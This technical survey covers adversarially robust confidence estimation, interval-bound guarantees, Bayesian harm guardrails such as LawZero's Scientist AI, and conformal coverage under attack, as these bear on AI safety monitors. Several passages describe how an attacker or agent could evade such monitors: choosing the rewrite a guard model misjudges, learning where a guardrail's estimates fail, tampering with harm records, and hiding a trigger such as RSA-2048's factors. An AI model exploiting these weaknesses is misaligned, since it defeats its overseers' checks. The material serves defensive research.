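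In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested ACET with ordinary photographs in place of noise. They measured the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random outlier, which is an image from none of the classes the network knows. Chance is 50%. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), with photographs of animals and objects as outliers, ordinary training gave 94.9%. A search that changed each pixel of the outliers by at most 3% of its range reduced this to 11.3%. ACET gave 100.0% before the search and 99.4% after it.

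ACET needs a supply of outliers as starting points. *TrustGAN* (du Mas des Bourboux, 2022) removes this requirement by training a second network, a generator, to produce images on which the classifier is wrongly confident. The two networks train in alternation. About a tenth of the classifier's training steps on generated images use an older copy of the generator, so that the classifier doesn't forget earlier attacks. In one example, a digit classifier with ordinary training identified a picture of a pangolin as a 5 with 81% confidence. After TrustGAN training, its confidence was 0.4%, on a scale where 0 is a random guess. Du Mas des Bourboux also notes that a classifier could satisfy the confidence term by never being confident, which is the same failure as setting *u* = 1 for every prompt.

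### Confidence that falls with the size of the change

Ordinary adversarial training requires a network to be highly confident in the right answer everywhere within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that this is why the training fails just outside the budget, since a network can't sensibly extend high confidence to arbitrary inputs. They trained networks to become less confident as the change to the input grows, so that low confidence would extend naturally beyond the budget.

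Their search looks for the permitted change that gives the highest confidence in any wrong answer. Training then uses a softened label, which mixes the correct answer with an even spread over all *K* classes:

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,y+\bigl(1-\lambda(\delta)\bigr)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Bigl(1-\min\bigl(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{10}$$

With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 1 when the image is unaltered. A change that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and lowers the target to 0.41. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is 0.10, the same as random guessing. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images, so the network still learns to recognise them confidently.

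The system rejects any image for which its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network classified correctly. They then ran several kinds of search and counted an image as an error if any search found a version that passed the threshold but was misclassified. The table gives these errors as a share of the images that could pass. The comparison networks had ordinary adversarial training and could also reject images.

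| Permitted change | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary | CIFAR-10 photographs, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 per pixel (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Up to 0.06 per pixel | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Limited total size (Euclidean distance) | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

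The new method did much better on most changes it had not been trained on, and it made fewer errors on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its error rate on unaltered images before any rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary adversarial training. But it did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 against the changes used in training. Even its better result on house numbers is too weak for a safety monitor, because about two in five of the images that could pass the threshold could pass it with a wrong answer.

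### Training networks to disagree

An ensemble of networks offers another quantity to train, the disagreement among its members. If *M* networks give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_M, a common measure of their disagreement is

$$U(x)=H\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m(x)\Bigr)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H\bigl(p_m(x)\bigr),$$

where *H* is entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and highest for an even spread. If two networks both give "safe" and "unsafe" a probability of one half, *U* is 0, since they agree that the case is a coin flip. If one is certain of "safe" and the other of "unsafe", *U* takes its highest possible value. Researchers therefore use *U* as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

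Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, trained ensembles of five networks in this way. For each training image *x*, a single search step of size ε produces an altered image *x*′ that should make the networks agree more. Training then penalises the quantity

$$\Bigl(\frac{U(x')-U(x)}{\log K}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\Bigr)^2.$$

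Since log *K* is the largest possible value of *U*, a step of half the maximum size should raise the disagreement by half its maximum. Unlike ACET, the method needs no outliers during training.

Everett and colleagues measured detection only at false-alarm rates below 1%, because users tend to reject systems that raise more false alarms than that. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ensembles did surprisingly badly. One trained on handwritten digits scored 0.53 at detecting images of pure noise, and the new training raised this to 1.00.

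| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | New training | Ordinary, after search | New training, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet photographs | Adaptiope photographs | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

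The gains were large for simple images but small for full-size photographs, and the CIFAR-10 ensemble got worse at detecting unaltered house numbers. Accuracy on the original classification task also fell by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

Young's warning about disagreement also applies here, because Everett and colleagues train the disagreement to track distance from the training images. The disagreement is better described as a learned measure of that distance than as a measure of ignorance, so it may miss a dangerous case that closely resembles a familiar one.

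### Replacing the search with interval bounds

A search can find a case where a bound fails, but finding none doesn't prove that the bound holds. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the search in ACET with a calculation that covers every permitted change. Their method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take.

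Take a unit with weights (2, −1) and an input of (1, 1), where each input value may change by up to 0.1. Both values then lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The output is highest when the value with the positive weight is as large as possible and the other is as small as possible, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. The opposite case gives the lowest output, 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the next layer receives a value between 0.7 and 1.3. For a whole layer with weights *W* and offsets *b*, the upper limits are

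$$\overline{z}=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\max(W,0)\,\overline{x}+\min(W,0)\,\underline{x}+b\bigr),$$

where the bars above and below *x* mark the upper and lower limits of the input. Swapping those two limits gives the lower limits of the output.

The resulting range always contains the true one, but it can be much too wide. Suppose the layer has two identical units with these weights, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculation treats the two units as if they could vary separately, so it gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. These errors build up over many layers. A network trained without regard to these ranges usually has bounds too loose to prove anything useful. GOOD therefore makes the bound part of the training loss.

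At the last layer, the method computes an upper limit *d*ₖₗ on how far the raw score of class *k* could exceed that of class *l*. The confidence for every permitted change is then at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-d_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no raw score can exceed another by more than 1, the network's confidence in any class is at most 1/(1 + 9*e*⁻¹), or about 23%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 couldn't be more than 22.7% confident in any class, however an adversary changed the image within the budget.

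The table shows how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 photographs from those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. Each pixel in the CIFAR-100 outliers could change by up to 0.01. Outlier Exposure trains for low confidence on outliers without searching for changes that raise it. GOOD100 applies the interval bound to every training outlier. GOOD80 applies it to the 80% that are easiest to bound and trains for low confidence on the unchanged images of the rest.

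| Training method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Separation, unaltered | Separation after search | Separation proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

ACET's proved score is zero because the interval calculation is too loose to prove anything about a network that wasn't trained for it, so the score doesn't show that ACET's confidence fails under attack. ACET did better than both GOOD networks against the search, but there is no proof that it would withstand a stronger one. GOOD100's proof guarantees a separation only slightly better than chance, and GOOD80's guarantee is below chance.

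The method did much better when familiar images and outliers were easy to tell apart. With house numbers as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, GOOD100 had an accuracy of 96.3% and a proved separation of 97.3%. However, a network can separate unaltered outliers well and still have a low proved separation. When trained on handwritten digits, GOOD100 separated unaltered letters from digits 99.0% of the time, but its proved separation was 3.3%.

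GOOD loses little accuracy because its guarantee doesn't cover images like those in the training set. An adversary could still alter such an image so that the network confidently mislabels it. A similar guarantee for a guard model would cover strange prompts but not rewrites of ordinary dangerous ones.

### Later tests of confidence under attack

More recent studies test whether adversarial training keeps confidence reliable when an adversary targets the confidence itself. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) examined attacks that leave a classifier's answers unchanged, so measuring accuracy does not reveal them. The strongest attack raised the calibration error from 5 points to 61 for a network that classified 88% of CIFAR-100 images correctly.

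Adversarial training helped only partly. When Obadinma and colleagues trained the network on images altered by this kind of attack, the error under attack was still 50 points. With ordinary adversarial training, the error was 43 points, but accuracy fell to 79%. A simple adjustment that raises low confidence values after training reduced the error to 22 points with no loss of accuracy. That adjustment suits a mostly accurate classifier, because most of the error came from the attack lowering confidence in correct answers. It would be a poor choice for a safety monitor, since it also raises confidence in wrong answers.

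Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They tested 23 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking, and concluded that these models resist attacks on uncertainty without a special defence. Most were underconfident before the attack, and many remained so after an attack designed to make them overconfident.

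The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Obadinma and colleagues also tested three highly ranked models from RobustBench. The models' calibration errors were already large without an attack, at 14 to 19 points, and rose only to between 21 and 25 points under attack.

### From pixels to rewrites

The experiments described so far used images, apart from one test of TrustGAN on radio signals. They are a poor guide to how much a guard model would gain, because the permitted changes to a guard model's input would be rewrites of a text, such as paraphrases, translations or new formats.

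Pham and colleagues came close to this approach. They trained their guard model on several formats of each case, but they tied its confidence to its average success rate across a fixed list of formats instead of searching for the worst one. If the model judges a case correctly in nine formats and wrongly in the tenth, its average success rate is 0.9, so training allows it to be 90% confident on the tenth format, where it is wrong. An attacker who discovers this will use the tenth format. A min-max version would search for the rewrite on which the model is most confidently wrong and train on that.

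Searching over text is harder than searching over pixels. A pixel can change gradually, so the search can follow the direction that raises the loss, but a word can only be swapped for another word. If each word in a ten-word prompt has four possible substitutes, there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, versions to consider. Interval bounds are also hard to apply to text, because a numerical range that includes every permitted rewrite would probably be too wide to prove much.

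The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether the correct label stays the same. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a tiny change to every pixel, but changing one word in "how do I kill this process" can turn a harmless question about computers into a request for help with murder. A search that starts from a dangerous prompt may also end at a harmless one. If training keeps the original label, the monitor learns to flag harmless text, so a person or another model has to check the labels of the rewrites the search finds.

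### A weak search makes a bound look safe

Training repairs only the failures that the search finds, and a test with a weak search can miss those that remain. Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of search with many starting points. On images of house numbers, the best single run found errors on 23.6% of images for their confidence-calibrated network, while all the runs together found 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the best single run found 52.1% and all the runs together found 56.0%. A comparison based on the best single run would have put the new method's advantage at 28.5 percentage points instead of 16.9.

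Searches often fail when the network's output is flat around the starting point. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that an outlier can leave every unit in some layer at zero, so that small changes to the image don't affect the output and the search has no direction to follow. They therefore also tested each network with altered images that had worked against other networks. Without this step, they would have considerably overestimated how well some methods resist attack.

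Everett and colleagues' results contain another sign that their search was weak. Their CIFAR-10 ensemble scored 0.68 at detecting unaltered house numbers but 0.84 after a search meant to make those images harder to detect. An adversary can always leave an image alone, so the true worst-case score can't be higher than 0.68. The single-step search must have missed much better attacks, and the other scores after search in that experiment may also be too high. Everett and colleagues leave stronger, repeated searches to future work.

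Ledda and colleagues had the same problem with the CIFAR-10 model whose uncertainty changed least under attack. Searches like theirs are known to give misleading results on that type of model, so they marked its result as unreliable.

### Changes outside the training set

A network can resist every change up to the size used in training and fail on slightly larger ones. Stutz and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ordinary adversarial training, using changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its error under attack was 1.7% within that limit and 100% when the limit rose to 0.4. The error of the confidence-calibrated version rose only from 7.4% to 11.9%. On CIFAR-10, however, doubling the limit raised that method's error to 92.4%, so its low confidence on attacked images doesn't reliably extend to changes larger than those used in training.

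*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinarily trained ones of the same design. The adversarially trained models were less overconfident, even on unaltered images, and their confidence helped to identify their mistakes. But under an attack unlike those used in training, their confidence identified mistakes about as poorly as that of the ordinary models.

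Staying within the budget doesn't guarantee good results either. Ledda and colleagues tested how well six of their models detected images from unfamiliar classes when an adversary tried to make those images look familiar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the attack lowered five models' scores from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The sixth model, which had the best score without an attack, fell from 0.840 to 0.348. That is below chance, meaning it usually rated the unfamiliar images as more certain than the familiar ones.

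### More false alarms

Preparing for the worst case usually makes a model more cautious in ordinary cases. Ledda and colleagues derived a formula for this in a simplified setting with two classes, unlimited data, and a search and training process that have reached a balance. If the true probability of a class is *z* and an adversary can shift the model's stated probability by up to β, the best probability for the model to state is

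$$z-\beta\,(2z-1).$$

This is always closer to one half than *z* is, as long as β is between 0 and 1.

For example, if a prompt has a 2% chance of being unsafe and β is 0.1, the model outputs a probability of 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.96, or about 0.12. If the operator wants an alarm above about 0.05, as in the earlier example, the correct decision is to let this prompt through, but the adversarially trained monitor flags it. The operator could raise the alarm threshold, but would need fresh labelled data to know how far.

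If training removes the distinction between familiar inputs and outliers, a higher threshold can't restore it. On CIFAR-10, GOOD100's separation of unaltered outliers was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for ordinary training. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the drop to training outliers that showed the same kinds of object as the familiar images. Guaranteeing low confidence on those outliers required lowering it on familiar images too. A guard model would have the same problem if its training outliers included many ordinary prompts.

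### No error rate without calibration

Adversarial training lowers an average loss on the cases that the search found, but a low loss doesn't give an operator a miss rate, the share of new dangerous cases that will go undetected. GOOD's proofs don't give one either, because they limit what the network can output, not how often its output is wrong.

To get an error rate, the operator can apply the miss-rate rule to the trained score, as with any other danger score. Calibration has to come after all training, because further training changes the scores and voids the guarantee. Adversarial training can still make the result more useful by separating safe cases from unsafe ones under attack, and it also affects the size of prediction sets.

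If the calibration examples are unaltered, however, the limit doesn't apply to altered cases. For example, Stutz and colleagues set thresholds that rejected at most about 1% of correctly classified, unaltered images. But when images could be altered, 39.1% of the house-number images that could pass the threshold could do so with a wrong answer. An operator could instead run a fixed search for alterations on each unsafe calibration example and calibrate on the altered versions. The limit would then hold on average for attackers who start from similar cases and use the same search, but an attacker with a better search could exceed it.

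## Can a search for the worst plausible hypothesis bound the risk of harm?

One way to bound the risk of harm is to search over explanations of the data, pick the most pessimistic one that is still credible, and use the harm it predicts as an upper limit on the real risk. Adversarial training, by contrast, searches for inputs on which a model's confidence is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that such limits can hold with high probability, but the proofs assume exact calculations, which are feasible only for toy problems.

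### The cautious bound

A theory, in this setting, is a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise, including how likely harm is after any action. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability *P*(τ). Bayes' rule then updates it on the data *D*, and the result is its posterior probability. If the observations *z* are independent, the posterior is

$$P(\tau\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\tau)\prod_{z\in D}P_\tau(z),$$

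where *P*_τ(*z*) is the probability that the theory gave to *z*. A theory gains weight when it predicts the data better than its rivals do.

Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to restart a server, and three theories about the server remain.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm from a restart |
|---|---|---|
| The server is idle | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| It handles appointments | 0.3 | 0.05 |
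| It carries the ward alarms | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 0.006 + 0.015 + 0.09 = 0.111. But if the server carries the ward alarms, the real risk is about eight times as high. Using the highest risk predicted by any theory would avoid this underestimate, but it would also block nearly every action, because some far-fetched theory predicts disaster from almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest prediction among the plausible theories only. They rank the theories by posterior, *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂ ≥ …, and count the *n*-th as plausible if

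$$p_n \ge \kappa\,(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n),$$

where κ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. For the idle theory, the ratio of *p*ₙ to the sum is 0.6/0.6 = 1. It is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 for the appointments theory and 0.1/1 = 0.1 for the alarm theory. With κ = 0.2, the alarm theory drops out and the bound is 0.05. With κ = 0.05, all three theories are plausible and the bound is 0.9.

The guardrail rejects an action when the bound exceeds a chosen limit. If the limit is 0.1, the guardrail with κ = 0.05 blocks the restart, and so would a guardrail that used the average. With κ = 0.2, the guardrail allows the restart because the cut-off discards the alarm theory. The average still gives that theory some weight, so a guardrail that used it would still block the restart. The bound can therefore be less cautious than a plain average if the cut-off is too high.

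### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems connect these bounds to the real risk. Both assume that the theories can be listed one by one and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero.

One theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that no two theories make identical predictions. Its bound is the harm predicted by the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, with no cut-off. In the hospital example the products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.09, so the bound comes from the alarm theory and is 0.9. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Any theory with a higher product must then predict at least as much harm, so the bound is at least the real risk. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, so an operator can't tell when the guarantee begins.

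The other theorem allows observations to depend on one another and on the agent's earlier actions. If κ is less than δ*P*(τ\*), where τ\* is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the real risk does not exceed the cautious bound for any action at any time.

The proof uses the same result about betting, Ville's inequality, that limits false alarms in a conformal test martingale. Let *W* be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When an observation *z* arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies *W* by *M*(*z*)/*P*\*(*z*), where *M*(*z*) is the average prediction of all the theories and *P*\*(*z*) is the true probability. The expected multiplier is

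$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{M(z)}{P^*(z)}\;\le\;\sum_z M(z)=1.$$

So *W* isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior, which is more than κ. The sum in the definition of plausibility never exceeds 1, so in that case the true theory always counts as plausible.

This guarantee is in one way much stronger than conformal coverage, which is an average over cases. It holds for every action at once, so an agent can't weaken it by choosing its actions cleverly. But the operator has to know something about the prior of the true theory. If the three hospital theories each began with a prior of 1/3, the guarantee holds with a probability of nearly 85% when κ = 0.05 and below 40% when κ = 0.2.

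### A test with an exploding machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game small enough for exact calculation. In each round an agent chooses one of ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden subset of the features determines each action's average reward. All 1,024 possible subsets are equally likely at the start. If the reward in any round exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail at each setting.

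The results depended heavily on κ. With κ close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With κ close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions fail in this game, was about as restrictive as a very small κ.

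These results are discouraging for the cautious bound. The true theory's prior is 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless κ is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee needs κ below 0.00005. At the intermediate settings, where the guardrail was most useful, searching for a pessimistic theory was not clearly better than averaging.

The bound also held more often than the theorem requires, but a guardrail with a large κ usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5. Its high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions. Marginal coverage has the same weakness.

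Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its risk limit was 10% per action, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Must the true theory be on the list?

The most serious objection is that reality may not match any of the theories under consideration. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin, where the only theories with prior weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. Say these theories put the probability of heads at 0.9 and 0.1. Whenever heads lead tails by four, the posterior odds for the heads theory are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If "harm" means that the next flip is tails, the cautious bound with κ = 0.05 is then 0.1, while the real risk is 0.5. More data doesn't help, because the posterior swings between the two wrong theories forever.

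A prior that merely puts too little weight on the truth is a milder problem. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that when the truth is one fixed value, any prior spread over several values will often give high posterior probability to some false hypothesis. The cautious bound can still hold in this case if κ is small enough, because it only requires the true theory to remain plausible, while an average risk estimate has no such protection.

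The usual reply is to make the list of theories enormous. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its results as "assuming a sufficiently broad prior". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that theories written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length can express every known scientific model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for the same kind of system, uses a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state a theory.

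This reply keeps the theorem valid but makes the guardrail much less useful. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to state has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 95% guarantee then needs κ below 4 × 10⁻³², which would admit so many theories as plausible that some would probably predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. One suggestion is to have a mentor show the agent harmless behaviour. Another is to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

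### When a neural network does the estimating

No computer can calculate posteriors over so many theories exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Small errors in these estimates can change the bound substantially. In the hospital example, suppose the network estimates the posterior of the alarm theory as 0.04 instead of 0.1 and gives the difference to the idle theory. With κ = 0.05, the alarm theory is no longer plausible, and the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.05. The network could also fail to generate the alarm theory, which has the same effect as leaving it out of the prior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

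An approximate bound also no longer holds for every action at once, and an agent could exploit the actions where it fails. Suppose the network badly underestimates the risk of one dangerous action in 10,000. This is a small problem if the agent's proposals are unrelated to the network's mistakes. But an agent that tries 10,000 independent dangerous actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent rewarded for approved actions might learn where the mistakes are. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

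The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. Under one theory, the data show whether harm occurred, and under another, they show only whether someone recorded it. Both theories predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so evidence can't separate them. With a small enough κ, both remain plausible, and the guardrail uses whichever predicts more harm. If tampering also counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

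### LawZero's safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on safe-by-design AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents that paper as a formal safety case. The proposed system, Scientist AI, is a network trained to estimate the posterior probability of statements about the world. Its guardrail uses the network to estimate the probability of harm, *p*, both if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set amount.

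This guardrail uses the average over theories rather than the worst plausible one. In the hospital example, it would start from 0.111. If leaving the server alone carries a 1% risk, restarting it raises the log-odds of harm by about 2.5.

The main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network whose errors systematically let harmful plans through. It groups networks by how far their answers are from the ideal posterior, as measured by the training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

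$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous network})\le C\cdot R.$$

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof adds up the groups, so the bound depends entirely on *R* and *C*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

They argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure is only an illustration, and it may be misleading because a single blind spot for slow manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards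 the network for the consequences of its answers, so nothing steers training towards the dangerous networks.

The theorem doesn't show that the guardrail's risk estimates are accurate. It measures danger by the ideal posterior, so it doesn't count hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover adversarial queries or uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The wider safety argument assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

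The paper proposes a safety margin to account for errors in the estimates. If the network's estimate is known to be within 2 percentage points of the ideal posterior, an operator with a 5% limit should approve only actions with an estimated risk below 3%. With a 0.1% limit, the same error would prevent the operator from approving any action.

The paper doesn't provide a way to measure that error. It assumes that the network's answers converge to the posterior on the queries it receives in deployment, but acknowledges that any network with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries, which an agent trying to get past the guardrail would look for. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave to future work an explicit estimator of the error, which would let the guardrail become stricter where its risk estimates are unreliable.

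### Searching for a network that disagrees

A more practical method searches over the weights of a neural network instead of over theories of the world. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, start with a trained network and look for another that explains the training data almost as well but gives a different answer on the case at hand. They compare this to a trial, in which the judge becomes unsure of the prosecution's story when the defence offers another that fits the evidence equally well. For a case *x* and a network with weights *w*, the search solves

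$$\max_{w'}\;\text{distance}\bigl(p(y\mid x,w),\,p(y\mid x,w')\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p(w\mid D)-\log p(w'\mid D)\le\gamma,$$

where γ is the largest permitted loss of fit. In practice the method, called QUAM, runs one search for each possible answer, pushing the network towards that answer and penalising it if it fits the training data too poorly. It then averages the disagreement over all the networks it met along the way, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

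An ordinary ensemble can miss such alternatives because separately trained networks tend to rely on the same features. For example, Feng and colleagues trained five guard models that gave nearly the same scores.

The table shows how well each uncertainty score separated the cases it should flag from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ImageNet-O contains unfamiliar kinds of object that classifiers tend to label confidently, and ImageNet-A contains familiar kinds that they tend to mislabel.

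| Cases to flag | Network's own uncertainty | Ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, for a network trained on digits | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| ImageNet-O photographs | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet-A photographs | 0.792 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs | 0.867 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

The gains are consistent but mostly modest. QUAM doesn't guarantee an upper limit on risk, because it averages disagreement and its search can miss networks that disagree. On ImageNet, Schweighofer and colleagues changed only the network's last layer, so the search couldn't find alternatives that rely on different features in earlier layers. An operator could still use QUAM's result as a danger score and set its threshold by conformal prediction.

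The search has to be repeated for every new case. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each photograph can require 1,000 searches. Searching only the most likely classes still gave better results than a common alternative that used the same amount of computation. A guard model with two possible answers would need at most two searches per prompt.

### Training against the estimated probability of catastrophe

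Some failures are too rare for any search over inputs to find. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, 10,000 test runs will almost certainly show none. But 10,000 runs without a catastrophe establish only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate much smaller probabilities, and explain how training a model to lower such an estimate would generalise adversarial training. An attacker would propose a distribution *Q* of inputs, and training would adjust the weights *w* to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe on it:

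$$\min_w\;\max_Q\;\hat p_w(Q).$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which *Q* contains a single input. When *Q* is a whole distribution, the attacker doesn't need to find an input that causes a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three features occur together, each present in one input in 1,000. An estimator that multiplies the three frequencies gives one in a billion, and training can reduce that estimate without a single example of a catastrophe. But if the features tend to occur together, the real probability could be as high as one in 1,000.

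Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output from small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects for having oversampled them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's raw scores and extends it to outputs that never appeared in the sample. Both did better than simple sampling, but importance sampling did best. This result is disappointing for the training proposal, because importance sampling still depends on finding the dangerous inputs.

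*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one input in ten reaches a first danger level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for eight levels, the probability of reaching the last is 10⁻⁸. A few hundred samples per level can be enough for a rough estimate, provided the danger score rises on the way to the rare event.

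Training against an estimate could also teach the model to fool the estimator without lowering the real probability. Some triggers are nearly impossible to include in a distribution. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a distribution written by someone who doesn't know them would almost never produce them. Even a perfect estimate of the risk under that distribution would be close to zero, so training against it would change almost nothing.

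## Can coverage be certified when an adversary alters the input?

Researchers have proved coverage guarantees for altered inputs, but only for alterations up to a size fixed in advance. Their methods suit small numerical changes to images and sensor readings, but work much less well for language-model monitors, because an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt without changing the request.

### How an alteration breaks the guarantee

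The rank argument behind conformal prediction depends on the new case's score being equally likely to hold any rank. An attacker picks the alteration that raises the true answer's nonconformity score the most, so the altered case tends to rank near the top. The calibration examples are unaltered, so the new case is no longer exchangeable with them.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) gives an exact formula for the coverage lost under the strongest permitted attack. The loss equals the share of cases whose clean score is below the threshold by less than the attacker can raise it. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and an attacker can raise any true answer's score by up to 0.20. Cases with clean scores between 0.50 and 0.70 are then no longer covered. If 30% of cases lie in that range, coverage falls from 90% to 60%.

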